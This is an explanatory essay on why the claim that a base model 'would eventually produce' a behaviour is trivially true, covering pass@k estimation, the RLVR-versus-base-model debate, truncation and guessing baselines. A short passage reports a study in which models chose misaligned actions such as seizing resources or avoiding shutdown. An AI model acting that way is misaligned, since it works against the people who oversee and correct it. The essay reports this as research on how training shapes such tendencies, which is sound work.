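# Why "a base model would eventually produce it" can be trivially true

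## What "the base model would produce it" is meant to show

Companies train AI assistants in stages, and researchers often want to know which stage gave a finished assistant some behavior, such as a way of reasoning or a tendency to refuse requests. One common approach is to sample many responses from the model as it was before the later stages. If the behavior appears, researchers argue that it was already there and that later training only made it more frequent. But a language model gives some probability, however small, to practically any text, so "it would turn up eventually" may be true of every model. The argument's value therefore depends on how often the behavior appears and under what conditions.

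### From base model to assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, stopping at an end marker or a length limit. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens, with lower temperatures favoring them more. Top-p truncation limits the draw to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The prompt, length limit, temperature and top-p value are together called the sampling settings, and changing them can change how often a response appears.

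In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and forum threads. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, calls a model with only this training a base model. A base model can already pass for a crude assistant if the prompt looks like a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant.

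Post-training is all the training a model receives after pretraining. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published a complete open recipe for it in *Tülu 3*. They fine-tuned base models on example prompts and completions, then trained them on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally used a method they named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model attempts a problem, and an automatic check compares its final answer with the known one or runs the program it wrote against tests. The reward is 1 if the check accepts the response and 0 if not, and training makes accepted responses more probable and rejected ones less probable.

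During RLVR, the model learns from its own samples and is never shown a solution. If every sample fails on a problem, there is no success to reinforce. This is a decent reason to suspect, before seeing any data, that RLVR mostly changes how often the model produces solutions the base model could already produce.

If RLVR can find ways of reasoning that pretraining did not supply, more of it should keep yielding new abilities. Otherwise, pretraining limits what RLVR can achieve. Knowing which stage a behavior comes from also tells a developer where to intervene for safety. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the pretraining text about AI. Each model then chose between two actions in a series of scenarios, where one action was misaligned, such as seizing resources or avoiding shutdown. The base model trained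 on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs, about 1% of the training text, reduced that to 9%. After identical post-training, and with a system prompt asking for good conduct, the rates were 34% and 9%, so most of the gap remained, and a developer who looked only at post-training would have missed its cause.

### Counting successes: pass@k

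Let p be the per-sample rate, the probability that one sampled response shows the behavior. The chance of seeing the behavior at least once in k independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The usual measure in this debate, pass@k, is this chance averaged over a set of problems, where a response "shows the behavior" if the automatic check accepts it. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) uses "coverage" for the share of problems that at least one sample solves.

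Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate pass@k from a larger batch. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that most later work uses. Draw n samples for a problem, with n at least k, and count the c that pass. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible k-sample subsets that contain no success. Suppose 2 of 10 samples pass and k is 3. There are 120 ways to pick three samples from ten, and 56 of them use only the eight failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. Putting the observed 20% straight into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 0.49. Chen and colleagues warn against that shortcut because it is biased; on average it comes out too low.

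Differences in the per-sample success rate, p, become hard to see when the number of samples, k, is large. Chen and colleagues include three programming problems that their model, Codex, solved with per-sample rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. At k = 1, the first problem is easy, the second is hard and the third is nearly hopeless. At k = 100, the chances of getting at least one correct solution are practically 1, practically 1 and 0.39. At k = 1,000, all three are above 0.99.

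The rate p describes a behavior, which is a set of many strings. Chen and colleagues ran tests on programs instead of comparing them with a reference text because countless different programs compute the same function. The rate of "solves this problem" is the sum of the probabilities of every response that solves it, and each of those responses is nearly always very improbable. If a model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability below one in a billion, yet the model may solve the problem on most attempts because many other wordings also count. A tiny probability for one string therefore doesn't indicate that the behavior is rare, and finding one such string doesn't establish that the behavior is common.

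### The result that made the argument famous

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) makes an early form of the argument. It found that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of the majority answer across samples but left pass@k roughly unchanged. The paper infers that the training made correct responses more likely without improving "fundamental capabilities". The comparison used two benchmarks and one starting model, which was already instruction-tuned.

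Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran the comparison on actual base models and on a much larger scale. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion, along with versions of each that other researchers had trained by RLVR with a reward for correct answers only. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems to AIME24, thirty problems from a hard American competition. The team gave both versions of each model the same prompt, without worked examples, and sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with up to 16,384 tokens per response. Base models' responses often ramble without examples, so omitting them probably put the base models at a disadvantage. The team drew 128 samples per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the two smallest.

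The RLVR models were better at k = 1, but the base models' scores rose faster as k grew and overtook them when k was in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its RLVR version by about 9 points at k = 128.

Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 themselves with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, and followed it through training. The scores are percentages of problems solved:

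| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

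Success on a single attempt at the training problems more than quadrupled, while coverage at 256 samples fell by three points. On the MATH500 benchmark, however, which was not part of this training, the model after 150 steps still had higher coverage at 256 samples than the base model, and so did the versions trained with each of the five other algorithms the team tried.

They went from "the base model covers at least as much" to "the reasoning was already there" on the basis of two further analyses. In the first, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME24 problems at least once, and its RLVR version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In the second, they measured perplexity, which is roughly how improbable a text is per token under a model, for responses to two AIME24 problems. Under the base model, the RLVR model's responses had about the same perplexity as the more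 predictable of the base model's own. This second piece of evidence is weak, because two problems is very few and low perplexity does not show how often the model would produce a response. The 200-token answer described earlier has a perplexity of 1.1, close to the minimum of 1, but a probability under one in a billion.

The team concluded that the reasoning abilities of RLVR models "originate from and are bounded by the base model". To address the worry about guessing, they added programming benchmarks and read some of the reasoning by hand. They also tested a model trained on long written reasoning from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and it stayed clearly above its base model along the whole curve. This counts in the test's favor, because it shows that the test can detect a model outperforming its base model at the sample counts they used.

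The paper was a runner-up for the best-paper award at NeurIPS 2025, the machine-learning conference, and the committee wrote in its summary that "RLVR optimizes within, rather than beyond, the base distribution". In their talk there, Yue and colleagues asked whether language models had reached their "AlphaGo moment", referring to the Go program whose 37th move in a famous game was a strategy it had discovered on its own. They answered that RLVR as the open-source community practiced it may not have reached that point yet.

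*Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (2026) reproduces the crossover on the grade-school problems, with the base model at 87.7% and the GRPO model at 86.8% for k = 64. But a variant that explores more during training stayed ahead of the base model up to k = 128, the largest k in the comparison, where it scored 92.9% against 91.4%. The crossover therefore looks more like a limit of one training method than of reinforcement learning itself. Researchers still interpret large-k curves the way Yue and colleagues did. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RLVR can get past the base model, but it also holds that if pass@k at large k has not risen, training has mainly moved probability around inside the base model's "existing reasoning support".

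### Existence claims and rate claims

In probability theory, the support of a distribution is, roughly, everything with a probability above zero. For a language model, that excludes almost nothing. Brown and colleagues note that any model giving every sequence some probability reaches perfect coverage with unlimited samples. Yue and colleagues acknowledge a similar objection to their own work, that even drawing tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct line of reasoning given an astronomically large number of samples. They reply that they needed only 128 or 1,024.

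The project page for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* gives estimates of how likely a correct answer must be for reinforcement learning to find it. Random typing from a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens produces a given 200-token answer with probability 1 in 30,000^200, a number with nearly 900 digits. According to the page, if the base model has one chance in 10,000 or 100,000 of giving a correct answer, reinforcement learning might find it with millions of samples, but at one in ten billion or less it almost certainly will not. The page also denies that the paper claimed reinforcement learning can never take a model past its base.

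"The base model would produce it" can be an existence claim or a rate claim. The existence claim is that the base model gives the behavior a probability above zero. The rate claim is that the base model shows the behavior at no less than a given rate per sample, under stated prompts and sampling settings. The pass@k curves support rate claims because k is finite and the settings are recorded. Taken literally, phrases such as "already included in the base models' sampling distribution" are existence claims, and readers who know only the slogan may take them that way.

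*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised pass@k for k up to 64 on competition mathematics and programming problems. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so it was not a base model. With 64 samples per problem, the trained model solved four AIME24 problems that the starting model had missed. Yue and colleagues replied on their project page that they had sampled the starting model more. It solved three of the four problems within 1,024 samples, and the fourth took 5,120.

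That does refute the idea that the starting model could not solve them. But the models still differ greatly in how often they succeed, which is what AceReason-Nemotron had measured. If k can be raised until the model succeeds, no result could count against the claim that the ability was there all along. The same problem arises in safety. In *Alignment Pretraining*, one model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and another chose it 9% of the time. Both "produce misaligned choices", so saying only that a model does this leaves out the difference between them.

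## Test whether the claim would be true of any model

The claim that "the base model would eventually produce it" is true of any ordinary language model sampled without truncation, so it is worth checking whether the claim could be false before looking at anyone's samples. The proof is short and doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

### The proof

At each position, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A score can be any finite number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

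p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where z_i is the score of token i, T is the temperature and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential of a finite number is always above zero, so every token gets a positive probability, however badly it fits.

*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) supports the same point with a different argument. Softmax probabilities solve an optimization problem that trades high scores against entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. The entropy term becomes infinitely steep as a probability approaches zero, which keeps every probability in the solution above zero. Replacing entropy with a quadratic penalty gives a different rule, sparsemax, which assigns low-scoring tokens a probability of exactly zero. The proof's first step would fail for a model sampled with sparsemax, but softmax is the standard choice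 for generating text.

The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, including that of the end marker. A product of finitely many positive numbers is positive, so every finite response has some chance of appearing, including responses no one would ever want. The same text can often be split into tokens in ways the model's own tokenizer would never use, and *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that softmax models give all those token strings some probability too. A behavior is a set of responses, so its per-sample rate p is at least as high as the probability of any one of them, and is therefore above zero.

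Finally, for any positive p, (1 − p)^k shrinks toward zero as the number of repetitions k grows, so the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)^k, tends to 1.

The existence claim is true for any p above zero, but the expected wait depends on p. Let W be the expected number of samples up to and including the first success. The first sample always counts as one, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the wait starts over, so W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p. A behavior with p = 10^-3 takes 1,000 samples on average, or about 17 minutes at one response per second. With p = 10^-9 it takes a billion samples, or about 32 years. If we draw each token uniformly from a vocabulary of 150,000, the probability of getting one particular 200-token string is 1 in 150,000^200, or about 10^-1035, and the expected wait at the same rate is more than 10^1027 years.

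### An untrained network passes too

The proof doesn't assume any training, so it also applies to a network with random weights. According to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026), an untrained modern model gives each of its V tokens a probability of 1/V times a random factor that averages one. In some designs, the output layer starts at zero, which makes the probabilities exactly 1/V.

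*Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) checked something close to this on a real model with 125 million parameters and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. At the first saved checkpoint of training, the average entropy of the next-token distribution after 71 different verbs was 8.857 nats, compared with 9.011 for a uniform distribution. That is roughly as spread out as a uniform choice among 7,000 tokens, so the model had learned almost nothing about what follows those verbs. Such a model would still "eventually" write any given 200-token solution to a competition problem, after roughly 8,192^200 (about 10^783) samples.

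The claim that a base model would eventually produce a behavior is true both of a model that learned the behavior in pretraining and of a model that learned nothing, so it doesn't help tell the two apart.

If RLVR adds nothing because the base model already gave every solution some probability, then pretraining also added nothing to the random network it started from. Neither did training on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, although Yue and colleagues treat that as a real expansion of what a model can do. The same argument implies that a model loses nothing in RLVR. Their 7-billion-parameter base model solved four AIME24 problems that its RLVR version missed, but the RLVR version also gives those solutions positive probability.

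Researchers on different sides of the debate accept this point. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) notes that training can raise a solution's probability from negligible to observable while leaving "nominal support unchanged". *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) calls strict support "too weak for capability analysis". Both papers replace the test of whether a solution's probability is above zero with a test of what a model can produce on a finite budget.

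The existence claim leaves out how likely a model is to produce the answer. If a trained model gives each token of the earlier 200-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 × 10^-10. For an untrained network with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the figure is about 10^-1035. Both are above zero, so the claim is true of both models, even though the probabilities differ by a factor of about 10^1026.

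### Monkeys with a deadline

The proof is the infinite monkey theorem with tokens in place of keys. The theorem, usually credited to Émile Borel or Thomas Henry Huxley, holds that a monkey pressing typewriter keys at random for an unlimited time is certain to produce the works of Shakespeare. *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem* (Woodcock and Falletta, 2024) works out what happens when the time is limited.

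"A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem" assumes a keyboard with 30 keys, each equally likely on every press, and one press per second. Each chimpanzee types for 10^9 seconds, a little over 30 years. The population stays at 200,000 until the heat death of the universe in 10^100 years, giving about 6.4 × 10^103 working lives. For a text of L characters on a keyboard of K keys, the expected wait is about K^L keystrokes. If M monkeys press N keys each, the chance that none types the text is approximately exp(−MN / K^L).

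| Text | Expected keystrokes | Chance in one chimpanzee's lifetime | Chance before the heat death of the universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bananas" | 2.2 × 10^10 | 0.05 | about 1 |
| "I chimp, therefore I am" | 9.4 × 10^33 | 10^-25 | about 1 |
| *Curious George* (about 1,800 words) | 10^15,155 | 10^-15,146 | 6.4 × 10^-15,043 |
| Complete works of Shakespeare | 10^7,448,366 | 10^-7,448,357 | 6.4 × 10^-7,448,254 |

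Woodcock and Falletta do not dispute the theorem, but they reject its conclusion as misleading for a finite universe, because adding chimpanzees or making them type faster would still produce far too few keystrokes. Even if every one of the 6.4 × 10^112 keystrokes in their scenario were instead a complete 200-token response from the untrained network, the chance of ever getting one particular string would be about 1 in 10^922.

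The monkey objection doesn't apply to the samples that Yue and colleagues drew, because random typing would never produce a page of correct reasoning in so few attempts. It applies only to the version of the claim that leaves out k. But as the first row of the table suggests, an automatic check of only a short final answer is much easier to pass by chance, since typing a short answer is much closer to typing "Bananas" than to typing *Hamlet*.

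### When the probability really is zero

The proof requires every score to be finite and every token to remain available for sampling. Many evaluations break the second condition by using top-p or top-k truncation. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens (this k is unrelated to the one in pass@k). Both methods give every excluded token a probability of exactly zero, which is equivalent to giving it a score of minus infinity. A temperature of zero is the extreme case, since the sampler always takes the top-scoring token and each prompt has only one possible response.

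People who train models have to work around these zeros. *Stale but Stable* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes the mismatch when the responses come from a truncated sampler but the training calculation uses the untruncated model. Its experiments avoid the mismatch by sampling at temperature 1.0 with both kinds of truncation turned off, which restores the full vocabulary.

Yue and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, settings that can remove even fairly likely tokens. Suppose a model gives four candidate tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. At temperature 1, top-p 0.95 keeps the first two. At temperature 0.6, the first token's probability rises to about 0.985, so top-p keeps only that token, and the second can't be sampled even though the model gave it a 6% chance. This assumes the sampler applies the temperature before truncating, as common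 libraries do.

If every correct solution to a problem needs at least one token that the sampler cuts, no number of samples will produce a correct solution. The claim that a base model would eventually produce one is therefore not guaranteed to be true with the sampler that Yue and colleagues used. It is true for the problems their base models solved, since the samples include correct solutions. For the other problems, the success rate might be tiny or exactly zero, and the data can't show which.

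In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) checked whether a truncated sampler could have chosen each token in human-written fiction, Wikipedia articles and news reports. Averaged over five open models, top-p 0.95 ruled out 3.9% of the writers' tokens, top-p 0.9 and top-k 50 each ruled out about 8%, and top-k 10 ruled out 18%. If exclusions were independent, a 3.9% rate would mean the sampler could produce only about 1 in 3,000 human passages of 200 tokens. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn against this calculation because exclusions can depend on one another. A behavior can also usually be worded in many ways, so a sampler can still produce it even when truncation rules out nearly all of those wordings.

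Truncation is useful because softmax has to give some probability to tokens that would never come next in real text. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues) proves that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution of text. However, a threshold also discards some tokens that could come next in real text.

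With truncation, the existence claim can be false, but it still doesn't test what a model has learned. If an untrained network gives every token equal probability, top-p 0.95 keeps 95% of the vocabulary. At the same setting, the trained models in the study by Garcés Arias and colleagues kept an average of 211 tokens per step. The untrained network can therefore write far more strings than a trained one, so if "can produce" means "with a probability above zero", pretraining would count as removing abilities.

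Other zeros come from the limits of software. Yue and colleagues stopped each response at 16,384 tokens, so the model could not produce a longer solution. In 32-bit arithmetic, positive numbers much below 10^-45 round to zero, so a token whose score is more than about 104 below the top score (at temperature 1) can end up with a probability of exactly zero.

Numerical precision limits the random draw too. One common sampling method adds random noise to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the largest total. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (2024) found that 32-bit noise can't exceed about 16.6, so very improbable tokens are picked less often than they should be. This caused a notable problem in masked diffusion models, which write by filling in blanks over many steps. The entropy of their text was 5.66 with 64-bit sampling and 5.17 with 32-bit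 sampling, and capping the 64-bit noise at the 32-bit maximum lowered it to 5.12. The paper found no notable problem in ordinary token-by-token generation, so precision is probably a minor issue for the models in this debate.

Finally, a computer's random numbers are determined by a starting value called a seed. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values. If every response starts from a fresh seed, with the prompt, settings and hardware fixed, at most 4.3 billion different responses can appear, out of about 10^1035 possible strings of 200 tokens. In *Duplicate results due to lack of entropy using multinomial without replacement?*, a forum thread about the machine-learning library PyTorch, a user found that drawing ten items out of a hundred used only one random value. If 32 bits fix the whole draw, almost none of the roughly 6 × 10^19 possible ordered draws can occur.

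A 32-bit seed limits which strings a sampler can produce, but that limit is not evidence that the model lacks an ability. Garcés Arias and colleagues write that, under truncation, which strings are unreachable depends on both the model and the sampling rule, and that changing the rule can make a string reachable again without changing the model.

### A capability boundary at unlimited k

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, define capability in terms of unlimited sampling. They study agents, which are language models that can use a tool, read the result and continue for several rounds. Here the tool searches ten paragraphs of text. PASS@(k, T) is the chance that at least one of k attempts, each with at most T rounds, ends in the right answer. A model's "capability boundary" at depth T is the set of problems for which PASS@(k, T) has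 a limit above zero as k goes to infinity. Under this definition, training expands capability if the trained agent can solve at least one problem that the starting model cannot solve "at any sampling budget".

By the proof above, the limit is 1 whenever the per-sample rate is above zero. With an untruncated softmax sampler, every model has some chance of producing any answer that fits within the length limit. Every problem with such an answer therefore lies inside every model's boundary, so no training method could expand the boundary.

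The paper's own figures show how easy it is to confuse "impossible" with "rare". It argues that a model limited to one retrieval cannot answer bridge questions, where the second search depends on what the first one found, no matter how many times it is resampled. Yet with one round of retrieval, the starting model answered 67 of 100 bridge questions at least once in 64 attempts. With no search, it answered three, perhaps from memory or by guessing.

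What Zhai and colleagues measured was finite. They drew 64 attempts per problem at temperature 0.7 and counted a problem as inside the boundary if any attempt succeeded. Their starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had already been through post-training, so the comparison doesn't involve a base model. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning on 200 questions from HotPotQA, a collection of questions that draw on two paragraphs each. They fine-tuned another copy on worked search examples for the same 200 questions. The test covered 100 mathematics problems without search, 100 comparison questions that need two independent searches, and 100 bridge questions. The table gives the number of problems solved at least once, with up to five rounds for the search questions:

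| Category | Starting model | Fine-tuned on examples | Reinforcement learning | Solved only after reinforcement learning | Solved only by the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

With a single attempt at bridge questions, the starting model scored 36.3% and the agent trained by reinforcement learning scored 33.5%. The agent overtook the starting model at about four attempts and led by four points at 64. Zhai and colleagues interpret the widening gap as an expansion of capability, since it is the reverse of the crossover that Yue and colleagues found in mathematics.

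Five questions gained and one lost is weak evidence. If each of the six had been a coin flip, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The starting model's failures also don't show that its success rate was zero. A model with a 1% chance of solving a question on each attempt would fail all 64 attempts more than half the time. In the paper's analysis of the five gained questions, the starting model typically retrieved a paragraph containing the right intermediate fact, then used it incorrectly in the second search. These near misses look more like a low success rate than an inability.

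To estimate the uncertainty, Zhai and colleagues simulated new batches of 64 attempts, using each problem's observed success rate as its true rate. A problem with no successes in the original batch therefore fails in every simulation, which amounts to assuming that the model could never solve it, the point in question. The simulated count of solved problems can never exceed the observed count. For the trained agent on bridge questions, the simulated count averages 77.2, with a 95% interval from 74 to 80, which excludes the observed count of 81. For the average to fall that far, around ten of those 81 questions must have had only a few successes each.

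The evidence for a difference from fine-tuning is somewhat stronger. The agent trained with reinforcement learning solved nine bridge questions that the fine-tuned copy missed, and the copy solved one that the agent missed. Coin flips would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time. The comparison still relies on a single training run of each kind.

Zhai and colleagues explain the gain as "reweighting", meaning that reinforcement learning shifts probability toward the more successful of the starting model's existing strategies "without meaningfully enlarging the underlying strategy set". Under their formal definition of the boundary, reweighting can't expand it. Reweighting multiplies probabilities, so any problem with a positive probability of being solved afterward had one before and was already inside the boundary. The explanation and the result are consistent only if the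 boundary means "solved within 64 attempts, at temperature 0.7, with up to five rounds". Read that way, the result is a sensible claim about rates. The starting model solved a few questions too rarely for a success to show up in 64 attempts, and training made those successes common enough to appear.

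## Work out what guessing alone would score

Even when the number of samples is fixed, some of a model's coverage may come from luck. If only the final answer is checked, a correct guess counts as much as a worked solution, and every extra sample is another chance to guess. A guessing baseline quantifies this by measuring the coverage of a strategy that ignores the problem and only draws or lists plausible answers. It takes a few lines of arithmetic and is best calculated before looking at the model's score.

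### When all answers are equally likely

Suppose a problem has M possible answers, the check accepts one of them, and a guesser picks uniformly at random each time. The per-sample rate p is then 1/M, so the guesser's coverage after k guesses is

1 − (1 − 1/M)^k.

With four options, 16 guesses all miss with probability 0.75^16, or about 1%, so coverage is 99%. With 30 possible answers, coverage reaches 95% at k = 89 guesses, when (29/30)^k first falls below 0.05. In general, with M possible answers, about 3 × M guesses give 95% coverage. AIME competition answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so M is 1,000.

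| Possible answers | 1 guess | 16 guesses | 128 guesses | 1,024 guesses | 8,192 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | over 99.9% | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 99% | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 42% | 98.7% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 1,000 (AIME) | 0.1% | 1.6% | 12% | 64% | 99.97% |

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) argues that on problems with numeric answers, pass@k at large k partly measures how often guessing succeeds. Its example is a probability task with only 30 possible answers.

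### The AIME scores

Wu and colleagues drew 8,192 samples per problem on AIME 2024 from what they call a base model, and it solved 28 of 30 problems (93.3%). Uniform random guessing would do better, averaging 99.97% with the same number of samples. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was not a true base model because it had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. Its RLVR version scored 83.3%.

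This doesn't mean the model was picking numbers at random. On a single attempt it got 31% of AIME 2024 right, about 300 times the guesser's rate. It also repeated answers far more often than a guesser would. Wu and colleagues measured an average entropy of 2.15 nats in the final answers across 32 responses to each problem. Uniform guessing would give about 3.44, because nearly all 32 answers would differ. Even the two problems the model never solved are evidence against uniform guessing, since a uniform guesser would miss two or more of the 30 only about three times in 100,000. A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer can easily miss a problem that blind guessing would get.

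The baseline shows that a score of 93.3% is not by itself evidence of ability. At k = 8,192, a model that reasons well and a program that prints random integers both score near the top, so the test can't separate them. A model can also benefit from guessing only some of the time. If one response in ten ended in a random integer and the rest were wrong, each sample would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being correct, and 8,192 samples would still solve 56% of the problems.

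The number of hits is more informative than whether there were any. Uniform guessing would produce about eight hits in 8,192 samples on each AIME problem, so a model that gets eight hits on a problem has only matched guessing, while 800 would clearly exceed it.

Yue and colleagues compare two models that solved 23 and 19 AIME24 problems, and the same arithmetic weakens that comparison. With the same 1,024 samples, a uniform guesser would solve 19 on average, and 23 or more about one time in ten. Neither model guesses uniformly, but a difference of four problems is hard to interpret when luck alone could account for most of each score.

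They did try to remove the guessable problems. They had the base model answer each AIME24 problem several times without any written reasoning. If it was right at least once but less than about 5% of the time, they treated the problem as guessable and dropped it. Problems it usually got right stayed in, since those were probably just easy. This left 18 of the 30, and the base model still overtook the RLVR model as k grew. In one respect this is a better control than the uniform baseline, because it uses the model's own guesses, which are not uniform. But the filter can miss a guessable problem if the model makes too few guesses to hit the answer. With 100 direct guesses, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, it would miss about 90% of such problems, and many of those would then be solved at least once in 1,024 full samples.

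### A list of common answers

On many benchmarks, uniform guessing is too weak a baseline because some answers are much more common than others. Suppose a share f_a of the problems has the answer a, and the guesser picks a with probability q_a each time. Coverage after k guesses is then

Σ_a f_a [1 − (1 − q_a)^k].

A guesser who knows which answers are common can do better still by going down a list without repeating an answer. The list's coverage is the sum of f_a over its answers.

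Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024), in *Keep Guessing?*, built this baseline for MATH, a dataset of competition-style problems. They ranked the answers in its training set by frequency. The list begins 2, 1, 3, 6, 5. Of the first 100 entries, 85 are integers. For k attempts at a test problem, the baseline gives the first k answers on the list, whatever the problem is. They compared it with samples that Brown and colleagues had already drawn from several models on 128 test problems.

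With 1,000 attempts, the list covered 73% of the problems and Llama-3-70B-Instruct covered 97%. To see how many samples the model needed, Yona and colleagues also tested a mixture of ten answers from the model followed by 990 from the list, which covered 91%. With 100 attempts, the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct covered 83%, as did a mixture of ten of its samples and 90 listed answers.

They proposed a normalized score, which measures how much of the room above the baseline the model fills:

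(model's coverage − list's coverage) / (1 − list's coverage).

For the 70-billion-parameter model at k = 1,000, this is (0.97 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73), or about 0.89. The mixture scores 0.67. The model is far better than the list, but ten samples are enough for about three-quarters of its lead, and the other 990 add much less than the rising coverage curve suggests.

The results for Pythia, a family of open base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were much worse. All eight of them fell below the list, so their normalized scores were negative. This changes the meaning of a striking result from Brown and colleagues, in which the 160-million-parameter Pythia went from solving 0.27% of MATH problems on one attempt to 57% with 10,000. That looks like a large hidden ability in a tiny model. But a fixed list of answers gets 73% with a tenth as many attempts, and it can't do any mathematics.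 (When Yona and colleagues read ten of the largest Pythia's correct responses, nine had faulty reasoning.)

As the baseline approaches 100%, the denominator of the normalized score approaches zero, so tiny differences produce enormous scores. With uniform guessing as the baseline, the 93.3% on AIME normalizes to about −240, which is meaningless. If guessing already solves nearly everything, the best option is to use a smaller k or a different benchmark.

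The baseline also doesn't depend much on having seen the training set. Yona and colleagues found that listing 1, 2, 3 and so on did about as well as the frequency list up to roughly 100 attempts. After that, the frequency list did better because it includes common fractions and negative numbers.

### Listing is harder to beat than drawing

Yona and colleagues themselves raise a reasonable objection to this comparison. All 1,000 answers on a list of that length are different, while a model sampled 1,000 times repeats itself and often gives far fewer different answers. The list therefore has an advantage that doesn't come from knowing which answers are common.

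On AIME, listing every integer from 0 to 999 solves every problem in 1,000 attempts. Drawing 1,000 integers at random produces only about 632 different ones, so it solves about 63% of problems. A model, which also draws its answers independently, could score below the list and still beat random guessing.

Which baseline to use depends on the claim. If the claim is that a base model's hits are too frequent to be luck, the fair comparison is a guesser who also draws independently, for example from the answer frequencies in the training set. If the claim is that sampling a weak model thousands of times is useful, the list is a fair comparison, because anyone with k attempts could use it instead. The Pythia result is decisive evidence against the second claim but only suggestive evidence against the first.

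Strong models can also score lower than a list. Yona and colleagues ran the same comparison on 128 factual questions, such as what position a given footballer plays, drawing the list from training-set answers to the same type of question. At large k, the list beat all four models they tested, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, because some types of question have very few possible answers. The training data contained only 52 different answers about playing positions but 9,608 about people's children. The list beat Gemini Flash on the types with the fewest answers and lost to it on those with the most.

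Answers that aren't on any list of common answers may still be guessable. One example is the question of which land mammal has the longest tail. "Giraffe" is not a common answer in the training data, but someone who lists land mammals will soon name it.

### Two guessers can produce a crossover

Guessing matters to the dispute over RLVR because it can produce, without any reasoning, the same crossover that Yue and colleagues found. *CyberSOCEval* (2025), a benchmark of security knowledge, provides numbers for an example. Each of its 588 threat-intelligence questions has six options, one or more of which are correct, and a response must select exactly the correct set. The paper calculates the scores of two random guessers. The first picks how many options to select, from one to six, then selects that many at random, and scores 1.74%. The second always selects two options, the most common number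 of correct answers, and scores 2.9%.

If both guess repeatedly, the guesser who always selects two options can solve only the 256 questions with two correct options, so its coverage can't exceed 44%. The other guesser is slower but can eventually solve every question. Its coverage is higher from 31 guesses on and reaches about 75% after 100.

Neither guesser uses any knowledge of security, and their curves differ only because the first spreads its guesses more widely. But if the curves came from a trained model and its base model, they would look like evidence that training had improved accuracy but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.
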